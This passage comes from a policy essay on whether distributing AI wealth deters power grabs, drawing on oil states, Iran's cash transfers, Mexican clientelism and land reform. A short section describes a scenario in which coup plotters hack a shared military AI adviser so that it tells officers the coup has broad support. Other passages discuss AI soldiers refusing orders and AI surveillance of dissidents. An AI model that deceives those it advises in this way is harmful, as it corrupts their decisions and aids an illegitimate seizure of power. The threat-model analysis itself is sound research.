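If Andersen and Ross are right, a government that collects little revenue from its AI companies is not yet a rentier state, even if those companies dominate the economy, because it still needs ordinary taxpayers. It may also have to please the companies. A government that owned the AI systems or taxed them heavily would be closer to the Gulf model.

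Norway, the usual counterexample, became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so it shows at most that oil need not destroy an established democracy. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that comparing Norway with the Congo proves little because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

Oil also differs from AI, which makes the comparison uncertain. Oil states still need human soldiers and police, who therefore have leverage over the ruler, whereas AI could replace them as well as the taxpayers. Most oil states sell to foreigners, so they can prosper even when their own people are poor. AI companies sell much of their output at home, and American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy. Companies would therefore lose customers if wages collapsed, unless they could sell to governments, other companies or the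 rich instead. The richest AI companies also grew up in a country that already had courts, opposition parties and elections. The evidence from oil is more useful for judging whether dictatorships last than whether such a democracy would fall.

### Why rulers may still need people

AI may replace some people much sooner than others. Boix thought it most likely that AI would take over low- and medium-skilled work while companies still needed highly educated workers. Those workers would gain leverage as everyone else lost it. Robots may also take longer to replace people than software does. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1, but building robots that match people at every task would still take major advances.

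AI companies still depended on people in 2026. Anthropic said that its model Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the company's research that it had measured. The disputes over Greg Brockman's donation and new data centres showed that employees and local voters could still constrain AI companies. The Pentagon also still relied on Anthropic for some of its AI. These examples don't show how long the dependence will last, and a company that needs its engineers may not need the public.

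The order of replacement matters as much as the speed. If machines replaced workers first, a ruler would still have to keep human soldiers loyal, much as oil states do. If machines replaced soldiers first, someone might seize the capital with a small robotic force but be unable to run the country during a general strike. Ordinary people could still make it hard for him to govern, even though they could no longer stop the coup. Their dividends would then matter mainly by influencing whether they joined the strike.

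AI could also weaken human soldiers without replacing them. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it sends everyone a message saying the coup already has broad support. The message could work like a broadcast from the captured radio station in Singh's theory of coups, except that the adviser could tailor it to each officer.

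### AI systems that refuse orders

Designers might build AI soldiers and officials that refuse illegal orders. Forethought expects strong pressure to design them this way, especially in armies and governments. A machine that reliably followed the law could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript or a corrupt general.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as illegal. When a president and a court give conflicting orders, each may claim to be following the constitution. An AI system might know less about the situation than a human officer, and a plotter could feed it false information. The plotter could also use other AI systems to search for a legal argument that the first system would accept. Forethought wrote that the military AI systems then in use were designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law.

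Copies of one system would also tend to make the same decision. In a human army, some battalions might join a coup while others resist it. If every robot used the same model, they might all refuse or all obey. This is why Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers and that no single person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup.

A dividend gives an AI soldier no reason to refuse an order to help seize power. If lawful machines protect the state, that protection comes from their design and the people who control that design, so it would work just as well in a country that shared no wealth.

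### Rivals and surviving institutions

A plotter who needs no workers may still face opposition from owners of competing AI companies, generals and foreign governments, who might lose everything if he won. By the earlier calculation, he would need to be almost certain of beating them. But Forethought warns that rising costs could leave only a few leading AI developers, and that the first to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. Rivals could also divide the gains among themselves, since they have much less reason to protect the public's share than to stop one another from taking over.

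Carvalho argues that if powerful AI became cheap enough for small organisations to run, the leading companies would have less power over everyone else, but elites would still stop needing workers. Von Knebel mentions that autonomous weapons may also spread beyond governments, which could maintain the threat of revolt. Relying on this to preserve people's bargaining power would be dangerous, since terrorists could obtain the same weapons.

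Institutions may also outlive the conditions that produced them. Parties, courts and election officials are used to working in a certain way, and politicians who owe their careers to elections have little reason to abolish them. Qureshi raised a similar objection with Hadshar, asking why people would accept losing rights that earlier generations had campaigned for decades to win. Hadshar agreed that the vote would probably survive in the United States but argued that it could end up deciding very little.

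Inertia can delay a power grab, but it gives people no new means of enforcing their rights. A ruler who ignores the courts and finds that nobody can punish him learns that he can do it again. Legislators who expect this have a reason to resist the first violation while police and soldiers can still refuse to take part.

### When a share of the wealth can still deter

Broadly sharing AI wealth can deter a power grab during the transition, while a plotter still needs help from many people who expect a takeover to end their payments. As AI replaces these people, the dividend deters less each year, even if the payments grow.

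*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense because people can demand more while others still need them. But a future ruler could repeal an early tax law once nobody could stop him, just as he could take back a vote granted early. The law would last only if the people who benefit from it kept some way to defend it.

Generous payments could also keep people quiet until AI has made revolt hopeless, and the public would then have given up its best chance to demand lasting power. Whether sharing AI wealth protects people therefore depends partly on how they use their leverage while they receive the money.

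Sharing could also deter power grabs for longer if some jobs proved impossible to automate, or if the law successfully reserved some for people. An army might require several officers from different units to approve any use of autonomous weapons inside the country. A plotter would then have to win them over or get around them. Such rules would be harder to keep in wartime, when human approval could slow an army down. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states towards delegating more to AI.

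If only a few people held these jobs, a plotter could more easily compensate them for lost dividends. If he needed 20 engineers and each would lose a dividend of $20,000 a year, he could replace ten years of payments to all of them for $4 million, which the head of a large AI company could easily afford. If each engineer instead stood to lose $10 million in assets, the cost would rise to $200 million. But this would work only if a takeover would destroy the assets. Shares in the plotter's own company might become far more valuable if he won, which would give the engineers a reason to help him.

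A dividend for everyone works best against a plot that needs thousands of people, when they could still stop it by refusing together and each knows that the others would refuse too. If a plot needs only 20 people, the dividend is an expensive way to influence them and would do little to change their minds.

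## Why cheap generosity may not last

A ruler who needs only 20 people to stay in power has little practical reason to pay a dividend to 100 million others. He might still pay it if it cost him almost nothing. If AI greatly increases what an economy produces, its owners could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny share of their income. Slight altruism, or a mild wish to avoid trouble, might then be enough to persuade them to do so.

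### How cheap a comfortable income could become

Suppose transfers take 20% of a country's output. If output grows tenfold while the population and prices don't change, the same transfers take only 2%, and after hundredfold growth they take 0.2%.

Scott Alexander defends the optimistic view in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear falling into a "permanent underclass". He notes that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that at worst these readers will each own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. In *Open Thread 415* he argues more seriously that after hundredfold growth, the rich would have to pass on only 1% of all wealth to keep everyone else as well off as today, and after millionfold growth only 0.0001%. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through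 government, so he expects the rich to give enough.

Alexander does not claim that this would protect democracy. He regards coups by AI executives and rule by a few rich people as serious dangers even if nobody is poor. He also warns that people who lose their jobs early may suffer badly before the economy has grown. At 10% growth a year, output takes about 24 years to increase tenfold. After five years, the transfers in the example would still take 12% of output, so the owners would have to keep giving for a long time before the transfers became cheap.

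Some readers of *The Intelligence Curse* replied to its warnings with a similar argument, that a few powerful people may go on caring about everyone else just as vegans give up meat although no animal can reward or punish them. The comparison is not very reassuring, since most people still eat meat. But one rich person can support millions of others, while a vegan can spare only the animals he would have eaten. If keeping everyone comfortable took 0.0001% of all wealth, someone who owned 0.001% could do it alone with a tenth of his fortune.

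### Willing to pay, but not bound to

People who can afford a payment may still not want to make it. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion but will not give you $77 just because he can spare it. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligent AI systems that care nothing for people, and he calls the analogy narrow. Many human owners of AI might well pay, because they usually care about others at least a little.

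Suppose an owner would give up a share a of his income for the sake of the recipients' comfort. If he stopped paying them, strikes and riots would cost him a further share t. He will then pay a share s of his income as long as

a + t > s.

Growth lowers s, which makes payment more likely, but automation lowers t, because people who do no work cannot strike. If t falls to zero, the payments depend entirely on a. A very small a is enough when s is 0.2%, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that a stays above zero. An owner who came to resent the recipients would stop paying even if the payments cost him nothing.

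The growth that makes a transfer cheap for the owner also means he gains little by stopping it, which supports the optimists' case. But if the recipients have no power over him, he also loses nothing by stopping it. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they can count on the money only for as long as he wants to pay it.

### A small risk every year

Even if the elite is unlikely to stop paying in any given year, it probably will over a long enough period. If the payments have a 1% chance of ending each year, they have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and are more likely than not to end within 69 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%.

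This calculation assumes that every arrangement is equally fragile. If half of them had a 2% yearly risk and the other half had none, the average risk would start at 1%, but 57% would survive the century. A dividend that has already lasted for decades is therefore probably safer than a new one.

It also matters whether people can get the payments back. Suppose the payments have a 1% chance of stopping each year, and voters have a 20% chance of restoring them in any year without payments. In the long run, people would then receive the money about 95% of the time. If nobody could make the owners start again, the payments would end permanently the first time they stopped. People can therefore rely on cheap generosity much more in a country where they still have political power.

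### What could end the payments

A new ruler may not share his predecessor's sympathies. If rulers change every 20 years on average and one successor in five would stop the payments, succession alone creates a 1% chance each year that the payments end. Longer lives might make successions rarer, but a ruler who lives for centuries also has more time to change his mind.

Generous owners could also fall behind their competitors. Suppose two owners have equal fortunes that earn the same return, but one gives away 2% of his wealth every year and the other gives nothing. After 50 years, the generous owner has only 36% as much as his rival. If he instead gives a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of his initial wealth, and both fortunes earn 20% a year, he never falls more than about 10% behind. A tax on all owners would avoid the problem, but only a government stronger than the owners could collect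 it.

Owners and recipients may also compete for the same resources. Suppose recipients spend a fifth of their transfers on land and energy, and AI companies bid up the prices of both as fast as output grows. If transfers start at 20% of output and must keep buying the same things, they would take 5.6% of output after tenfold growth, and their share would never fall below 4%, however much the economy grew.

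People will probably come to think they need more, too. If they expect three times today's income while output grows tenfold, the transfers will take 6% of output instead of 2%. An income that seems comfortable now might not buy the medical treatment that keeps richer people alive. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suspects that voters would feel less generous towards rich people who never worked and never died. In a democracy, such feelings could lead to higher payments. But owners who held all the power might see demands for more as ingratitude, or decide that people who do no work deserve less.

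The number of recipients could also grow. A commenter on *Should UBI be a top priority for longtermism?*, a discussion of universal basic income, warns that a guaranteed income per person would encourage groups to multiply in order to claim more resources. Alexander also thinks that if technology let people raise thousands of children, someone would have to limit how many they could have. Whoever set the limit would gain a great deal of control over recipients' families.

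Finally, owners who pay the dividend only to avoid trouble will compare its cost with that of alternatives such as repression. If growth reduces the cost of the dividend to 0.2% of output, but surveillance and robot police could keep order for 0.02%, repression would cost a tenth as much. The owners would then keep paying only if they disliked repressing people or cared about them.

### How Iran's payments shrank

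A government can also let a payment lose value without repealing it. Until 2010, Iran kept petrol at the equivalent of 10 US cents a litre. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) describes how President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government sharply raised the prices of fuel and other basic goods that December and compensated people in cash. The government had planned to pay only poorer households, but so many people objected to how officials had classified them that it decided to pay everyone. Each person received 455,000 rials a month, or $45 at the official exchange rate. An average household received about two-thirds of the minimum wage.

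The payments reduced poverty. *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran* (Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, 2019) estimates that about 12% of Iranians were poor in 2011/12, and that 22% would have been without the payments.

But the amount stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose. By 2013 it bought less than half of what it had bought in 2010, and by 2017 only 30%, an average loss of about 16% a year. At the end of 2018, each person's payment was worth less than $5 at the unofficial exchange rate. According to the Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran*, the transfer lowered the poverty rate by 11.3 percentage points in 2011/12 but by only 6.4 points four years later.

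Ahmadinejad's successor, Hassan Rouhani, took office in 2013. His government wanted to be rid of the programme but did not dare to abolish it. In 2016 parliament passed a law that would have excluded some 24 million people, but the government removed only about 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. In 2018 it dropped a plan to exclude millions more after unrest in about a hundred cities. Karshenas and Tabatabai conclude that the government seems to have chosen to let inflation gradually end the programme instead.

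Economists disagree about how far the programme caused the inflation that eroded it. The Economic Research Forum (2017) points out that the programme ran a deficit of about 25%, which the government covered by printing money. Karshenas and Tabatabai doubt that the transfers raised prices much. Inflation rose in the first months, fell later that year, then accelerated as international sanctions tightened and the currency lost value.

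It is encouraging that the programme survived a change to a government that did not want it. However, that government had reason to fear unrest, which a ruler with robot police might not. Iran was also short of money, so its experience does not show that very rich owners would let a cheap dividend shrink. But it shows that a plotter who could not quietly stop a dividend might still quietly reduce it.

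A law could require the dividend to rise with prices, but a ruler who controlled the official statistics could understate inflation. The law could instead fix the dividend as a share of national output. Recipients would then benefit from growth, but a dividend that started at 20% of output would stay at 20%. It would never become cheap, and the owners would have as much reason to get rid of it as before.

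### Whether comfort weakens resistance

People who live well may have too much to lose by opposing a power grab, so a plotter could use a dividend to keep them quiet. But a good life also gives them something to defend. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether they think the plotter would keep paying the dividend.

In this example, a woman belongs to a large group that decides together whether to protest against a takeover. A protest would raise the chance of defeating the takeover by 20 percentage points, but each protester would have a 2% chance of going to prison and losing her dividend for good. Apart from the dividend, the woman values living in a democracy at $100,000. The table shows how her choice depends on the dividend's lifetime value and on how likely she thinks the new ruler is to keep paying it.

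| Value of the dividend | Chance that the new ruler keeps paying | Expected gain from protesting | Expected loss from prison | Does she protest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 75% | $70,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| $3 million | 75% | $170,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | 95% | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| $3 million | 95% | $50,000 | $60,000 | No |

A larger dividend gives a citizen more reason to protest against a takeover if she doubts that the new ruler will keep paying it. If she is almost sure that he will, it keeps her at home, because she is more likely to lose the dividend by protesting than by accepting the takeover. If she had to decide alone, she would probably stay at home in every case, since one protester hardly affects the result.

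Iran offers some evidence that cash payments can buy public acceptance. Its government used them to win support for price rises that Karshenas and Tabatabai think would otherwise have been inconceivable. But people who accept higher petrol prices in return for money may still reject a dictator who offers them money.

The payments did not end political opposition. Brookings' *Iran* reports that one day in February 2011, two months after they began, thousands rallied in Tehran for the opposition Green Movement. A few blocks away that day, a small crowd protested because their applications for the cash had gone missing. Nobody knows how many more people would have joined the rally without the payments.

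There is also evidence that people will defend a benefit. Iranians resisted being removed from the programme, and their complaints won back many of the lost payments. But they were defending their income rather than a democratic constitution.

Sharing wealth generously may help to stabilise democracies as well as autocracies. Saudi Arabia used cash to calm its people in 2011. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while natural resources helped to make them rich, and that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. These cases only suggest that the spending helped, because the countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the money.

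## How payments can make recipients dependent on the payer

A ruler can keep people quiet by making them comfortable, but he has more power over them if he can stop paying anyone who opposes him. Clientelism means giving people benefits in exchange for political support and threatening to withdraw them if that support ends. For example, a mayor might send a water truck only to families who have promised him their votes.

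The alternative is to pay everyone who qualifies under a fixed rule. Political scientists call a benefit programmatic if its rules are formal and public and politicians in office cannot manipulate them. *How Incumbent Politicians Respond to the Enactment of a Programmatic Policy* applies this definition to snow subsidies. A government that raises pensions just before an election may be hoping for votes, but this isn't clientelism, because pensioners who vote for the opposition get the same increase.

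### What gives a payer leverage

A payer has power over recipients if it can choose who gets the money, if it can find out who is loyal, and if the recipients have little other income. A simple formula combines these conditions:

leverage = income lost if cut off × chance that disloyalty is detected and punished.

Suppose a woman receives $20,000 a year from her government and could replace $15,000 of it by finding a job. Losing the payment would then cost her $5,000 a year. If going to opposition meetings gives her a 5% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $250 a year, which many people would accept.

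The formula counts only dollars, so it understates the threat to the poor. Losing $5,000 hurts much more if the money would have paid for food. The threat is also easy to believe, because a ruler saves money by stopping a dissident's income but has to pay to keep her in prison.

### How Mexico's ruling party kept its voters

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000, although other parties could compete in regular elections. In *Voting for Autocracy*, Magaloni argues that fraud alone cannot explain the party's long rule, because for decades it won most elections by large margins with little need to cheat. The party used election results to see where its supporters were, then rewarded them with government funds and withdrew benefits from voters who defected.

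An essay from the Hoover Institution explains how this could work even on voters who disliked the PRI. Local governments received 80% of their funds, on average, from higher levels of government that the PRI controlled. If a town elected an opposition mayor, the central government withheld its money. With only the other 20%, the mayor would have had to spend five times as efficiently to provide the same services. Even if most towns preferred the opposition, none wanted to be the first to elect it.

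If enough towns switched together, the PRI would lose the national government and could no longer punish any of them. This began to happen in the 1990s, when the opposition's share of single-member congressional districts rose from about 8% in 1994 to nearly 50% in 1997. The debt crisis of the 1980s had left the party with less money to hand out, and trade with the United States had given some towns other ways to prosper. The towns that switched to the main opposition party were richer, faster-growing and more involved in trade.

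This pattern fits the formula, since people with other opportunities had less to lose. But richer towns may also have had more educated voters and better-organised opposition parties. Magaloni notes that the opposition did not field candidates in most rural areas, so the PRI often won there without having to threaten anyone. In *The Politics of Vote Buying* (2006), she adds that scholars agree that patronage was important to the regime but disagree about how votes were bought and how much this helped the party survive.

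The PRI's land reform may have created a more lasting dependence. It gave peasants communal land with restricted property rights. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, which uses data on Mexican states from 1917 to 1992, argues that this arrangement made peasants depend on the regime for survival. The state handed out more land in election years.

Stronger legal rights seem to have weakened the PRI's control over peasants' votes. Between 1993 and 2007, a programme gave peasants certificates for land they already had the right to use, so that a third party could enforce those rights. Castaneda Dower and Pfutze find that this raised turnout for the opposition. The effect disappeared in municipalities where the PRI had already lost a local election and with it the power to reward and punish. If the certificates had worked by generally raising income or confidence, they would probably have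 affected votes there too, so this is good evidence that they worked by protecting people from the PRI.

### Regimes that redistribute to gain control

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite pays the poor because it fears revolt. Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018) argue that authoritarian regimes often redistribute on their own initiative to strengthen their monopoly on power. They call this "coercive distribution". Taking wealth from rival elites weakens people who could organise against the regime, and giving some of that wealth to the masses makes them depend on the regime. Their evidence comes from statistics on Latin America and the world, and from case studies in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East.

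Albertus (2011) found in *Political regimes and redistribution* that dictators who expropriated elites tended to stay in office longer. This may be partly because only a dictator who is already secure dares to attack the elite. Still, the theory is a reason to worry about an AI dividend introduced without public pressure. A president who funded it by taxing AI companies that might oppose him would also become the source of everyone's income.

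### A water tank that changed votes

The best evidence that secure resources make people less dependent on politicians comes from north-east Brazil, where droughts are common and many poor families ask local politicians for water or medicine. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) tested whether a more reliable water supply would reduce families' dependence. They worked with an organisation that builds cisterns, which store up to 16,000 litres of rainwater or delivered water and cost about $1,000 each.

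The researchers randomly assigned cisterns, by neighbourhood, to 615 of 1,308 households in 40 municipalities. An international development agency paid for the cisterns, and local politicians had no say in who got them. Building began in January 2012, nine months before municipal elections.

Over that year and the next, about 18% of adults in the comparison group asked a politician for a private benefit. Being assigned a cistern reduced this share by 3 percentage points. The reduction seems to have come entirely from people who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign, a rough sign of a clientelist relationship. Among them, the share making requests fell by about 11 percentage points, from 28.5%. The researchers detected no change among everyone else.

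The researchers also estimate that a cistern lowered a person's chance of voting for the incumbent mayor by about 10 percentage points. They knew which voting machine each participant used, so they could compare machines at the same polling place that had different numbers of people from the cistern group. This estimate is much less certain than the one for requests, because its standard error is almost 6 points and its size depends on assumptions about how many relatives and neighbours the cisterns also influenced.

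Other explanations fit the evidence less well, because people with cisterns did not think less of the mayor's honesty or competence, and politicians visited them just as often. Bobonis and colleagues later reported that outside researchers had reproduced their results.

The survey also shows how politicians can learn who is loyal when ballots are secret. Nearly half of the respondents had publicly declared support for a candidate by wearing a sticker, hanging a banner on their house or displaying campaign material at a rally. Such declarations were 6.6 percentage points more common when rainfall was one standard deviation lower, apparently because people who expected to need help made their loyalty easier to see.

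Bobonis and colleagues compare clientelism to insurance. Voters support a politician at every election and ask for help when the rains fail or someone falls ill. In the theory that inspired their experiment, politicians undermine public help for the poor so that people keep needing this private insurance. A ruler who controls an AI dividend could have a similar reason to discourage private charities, local relief funds or jobs outside his control.

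### Grants that did not buy loyalty in Uganda

In 2008, the Ugandan government invited groups of young people to propose small businesses. Of 535 eligible groups, it chose 265 at random and gave them grants of nearly $400 per person. After four years, the programme had raised employment by 17% and earnings by 38%. Yet Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018) found in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and that they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition.

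Blattman and colleagues suggest that people who earned more no longer needed to trade their votes for favours. Recipients may also have credited someone else with the grants, or influenced one another's politics by working in groups. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

In both countries, people received something that a politician could not easily take back. A cistern stays with the household, and a one-off grant leaves the government with no later payment to withhold. A monthly dividend of the same total value might have a different effect. The experiments support giving people secure resources, but they do not show that regular income from a ruler would make people independent of him.

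### Votes won without threats

A payment can win votes even if nobody threatens to withdraw it, because recipients may feel grateful to the party that introduced it. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, tested this with large experiments on two Mexican programmes, one for health insurance and one for cash transfers. They found no clear effect on support for the incumbent party.

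Some American programmes did change votes. During the New Deal, one agency, the WPA, gave people government jobs while another, the PWA, subsidised jobs in private companies. *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* finds that the WPA increased support for the Democrats, who had created both, but that the PWA had no detectable effect. People seem to reward a party when they can easily see that the government is paying them.

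Avenancio-Leon, Howard and Mullins (2026) find in *Dissecting Racial Politicization* that the food stamp programme made Black recipients more likely to register and vote as Democrats, and that it affected elections for at least half a century. They argue that parties may deliberately shape how voters see such programmes.

Gratitude is less dangerous than dependence because grateful recipients remain free to change their minds, though it could still help a leader who is dismantling checks on his power. A fixed payment rule does not prevent this, but paying dividends from an independent fund, without a politician's name on them, might reduce the effect.

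### When the dividend is the only income

AI could remove two of the limits on the payer's leverage. If AI did most of the work, the woman in the earlier example could not find a job, so she would lose the full $20,000 if the government cut her off. If AI also analysed messages, purchases and camera footage, the chance that the government would catch and punish her might rise from 5% to 80%. Going to opposition meetings would then cost her $16,000 a year on average, 64 times as much as before.

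The ruler's leverage would be smaller if the system often punished loyal people by mistake. If it cut off 10% of them, the woman would face that risk even if she stayed at home, so going to meetings would raise her risk by only 70 percentage points, at an expected cost of $14,000. A ruler who punished people at random would have no leverage at all, because obedience would not protect anyone. Better surveillance therefore increases a ruler's leverage partly by reducing the risk that obedient people are punished.

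Monitoring citizens has also been expensive. If paying people to watch one citizen cost $500 a year, watching 100 million would cost $50 billion. If AI could do it for $5 each, the total would fall to $500 million, or 0.025% of the $2 trillion dividend.

Automation would also make it less safe to protest in a large crowd. Suppose officials can investigate and cut off 10,000 people a month. If a million people protest, each has only a 1% chance of losing the dividend that month. Software could stop all million payments in an afternoon. But the threat of losing the dividend would then no longer deter those people, and their anger might spread to relatives who had to support them. A careful ruler would more likely suspend payments for a few months, or punish enough organisers to frighten the rest.

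A dividend would help people resist a power grab if the ruler couldn't stop it, but if he controlled it, he could threaten to take it from any official who considered refusing him. Suppose an official earns a salary of $40,000 on top of a $40,000 dividend, and the president orders her to falsify an election result. If nobody can stop her dividend, she can refuse, lose her job and still live on half her former income. If the president controls the dividend, she could lose her entire income by refusing.

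### Who should pay

A national government can pay everyone and finance the dividend with taxes. It also runs the police, the population register and often the courts, so a ruler who captures it can identify opponents and stop their payments. Central control can protect people from local bosses and still leave them vulnerable to the president. *Political Economy of Social Spending by Local Government* points out that Mexico's cash programme Oportunidades left municipalities no discretion over who received money. The central government still chose the recipients and paid them.

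Payments from a single AI company might be no safer than payments from a government. If people also used the company's AI for work, letters and medical advice, the company could know more about their opinions than the government does. It might be able to change who qualifies by editing its terms of service, and recipients could not vote its managers out. A government could also use its power over permits and contracts to press the company to cut someone off.

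Paying each person from several independent funds would reduce any one fund's leverage. If five funds each paid everyone $4,000, a hostile manager of one fund could take only $4,000 from the woman in the example. At the same 80% chance of punishment, that fund's leverage would be $3,200 instead of $16,000. Having each fund pay a different part of the population would not help in the same way, because each person would still depend on one payer.

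A ruler could try to pressure all five funds. If each had an even chance of giving in, independently of the others, the woman would lose $10,000 on average, the same as with a single payer equally likely to give in. But her chance of losing everything would be about 3%, compared with 50% with the single payer. This protection would disappear if the funds used the same bank, the same list of eligible people or the same payment software.

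### Safeguards against a selective cut-off

The table compares five safeguards by how they affect each source of leverage.

| Safeguard | Choosing who gets money | Observing loyalty | Dependence on one income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to everyone | Removes most excuses for excluding people | No effect | No effect |
| Automatic payment | Takes routine decisions away from officials | No effect | No effect |
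| Several payers | Limits each payer to its own share | No effect if they share data | Gives people other income |
| Independent courts | Can reverse a cut-off | Can restrict surveillance | Can shorten the time without money |
| Identity checks outside the ruler's control | Remove a way to block individuals | Remove one source of data | No effect |

A dividend for everyone makes it easier to notice when a ruler withholds payments to punish particular people, since any citizen who isn't paid has an obvious complaint. The ruler could still exclude people by declaring them criminals, terrorists or non-residents. The law would therefore have to forbid stopping payments for such reasons, even when the public dislikes the recipients.

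Automatic payment has a similar weakness, because somebody maintains the software. A local official could no longer demand a favour before approving a payment, but a single engineer could secretly add a list of people not to pay. This would be harder if several separate institutions had to agree before any payment was stopped. Outside auditors could also check whether people who criticise the government lose their dividends more often than others. *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary clientelism in Brazil and found that randomly assigned audits reduced both politicians' campaign handouts and citizens' demands for private benefits.

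Courts help most when they act quickly. Suppose a woman's lifetime dividends are worth $200,000 today, as in an earlier example. If the payments are cut off, she has a 90% chance that a court will restore them after six months, without back pay. Her expected loss is $29,000. If the law required payments to continue until the court ruled, her expected loss would fall to about $20,000, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that she loses the case. If the ruler's influence over judges reduced her chance of winning to 50%, her expected loss would be about $100,000 under either rule. Courts alone are therefore a weak safeguard against a ruler who attacks the courts first.

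A digital identity check could let a ruler get around all the other rules. A person legally entitled to a dividend could not collect it if the only approved system stopped recognising her face. If she had to use the same system for every purchase, the government could also track where she went and what she bought. People should be able to prove who they are in several ways, such as with paper documents or through a bank or local office that the ruler does not control. This would allow more fraud. If 2% of a $2 trillion annual dividend went to false claims, the programme would lose $40 billion a year. Checking for duplicate claims after paying could recover some of that without giving anyone the power to block a payment in advance.

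Of these measures, only having several payers gives people another income, but paying dividends in advance could provide a temporary substitute. Someone paid weekly may run out of money within days of being cut off. Someone who receives a year's dividend in advance and saves some of it could join a general strike against a coup and live on those savings for months if the ruler stopped the payments.

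## Whether public ownership of AI capital can secure people's income

Someone who has saved a year's dividend can hold out for months against a ruler who stops her payments. If she owned shares in AI companies, she might hold out much longer, because the income would come from her own property. The shares could also give her some say in what the companies do. But shares are legal rights, and a ruler who has just overthrown the legal order may be able to cancel them.

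### Taking assets once instead of taxing them every year

More equal ownership lowers the taxes that voters want, which gives the rich less reason to stage a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 paper adds that the redistribution must be costly to reverse. In their model, redistributing assets shrinks the economy, but voters in a very unequal country may still redistribute more than would maximise their own incomes under a secure democracy, because this prevents a coup.

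Acemoglu and Robinson cite Costa Rica, which reformed education and landownership after democratizing in 1948, and Venezuela, which redistributed 19% of its farmland after democracy returned in 1958. Both democracies lasted for decades, but Costa Rica had also abolished its army, which is a more direct way to prevent coups.

The most dangerous time is before the reform takes effect. Land reform takes years to carry out, and owners who know what they are about to lose can use the delay to organise a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, two years after an agrarian reform began, and in Chile in 1973, when Salvador Allende's government was speeding up its own. Brazil's 1964 coup came after President Goulart tried to bypass Congress to push through land reform. These coups had other causes too. The CIA organised the one in Guatemala, and Chile was in a deep economic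 crisis.

Suppose an AI owner earns 10 a year, and the legislature votes to transfer half his shares to the public from next year. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier examples, the present value of his income is 10 + 9 × 5, or 55. A successful coup would destroy 30% of this year's income but save his shares, leaving him with 7 + 9 × 10, or 97. If a failed coup would leave him with nothing, attempting one has the higher expected value when its chance of success is above 55/97, or about 57%. If the legislature wanted only 5% of his shares, the chance of success would have to be above about 98%.

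The table compares his position before the transfer with his position a year later, when the public holds the shares and he earns 5.

| When he considers a coup | What success would do | Chance of success he would need |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | Prevent it | 57% |
| After the transfer | Return all the shares | 53% |
| After the transfer | Return 43% of the shares | 74% |
| After the transfer | Return none of the shares | A coup never pays |

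Passing a reform safely achieves little if a coup could undo it. In Chile, 43% of the land that Allende's government had expropriated later went back to its former owners or left the reform in other ways. In Venezuela, the soldiers who took power in 1948 immediately repealed that year's land reform law.

Farmland is hard to take back because families live on it, and soldiers may have to evict them one at a time. A new government could take back shares quickly by changing the entries in a register. Acemoglu and Robinson's condition therefore fits land reform better than it fits a transfer of shares in AI companies.

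### Ranking proposals by control over capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares ways of sharing wealth once AI and robots can do people's work. It ranks them by how much control people would get over the capital that produces their income.

Philanthropy provides the least secure income, because the recipients control nothing. A basic income is more secure, since voters can still choose the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A state fund also gives the government a shareholder's rights, which it keeps if the company moves abroad. Individual ownership gives citizens those rights directly. Income is most secure when citizens own machines that they can switch off, just as workers can stop production by going on strike.

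Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this order isn't strict. A democratically run fund with a large block of shares could influence a company more than millions of small shareholders acting separately.

They also ask why the state should give people capital instead of cash to buy it with. People used to living on wages may save too little, and the state may be able to invest more cheaply or in private companies that are closed to small investors. The reason most relevant to power grabs is that wide ownership may protect people other than the owner. A woman who spends her whole dividend on holidays leaves a little more of the country's capital in the hands of people who might misuse it, and she has no reason to consider that.

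Trammell and Ho warn against assuming that payments without ownership must collapse. Rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, and this could continue indefinitely. However, elderly people vote, and most younger people expect to grow old. These payments also come from governments that still need most other adults to work.

### A state fund that pays dividends

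In a state fund, citizens usually have no shares of their own. The government or its appointed managers vote the fund's shares, and the legislature decides what happens to the income.

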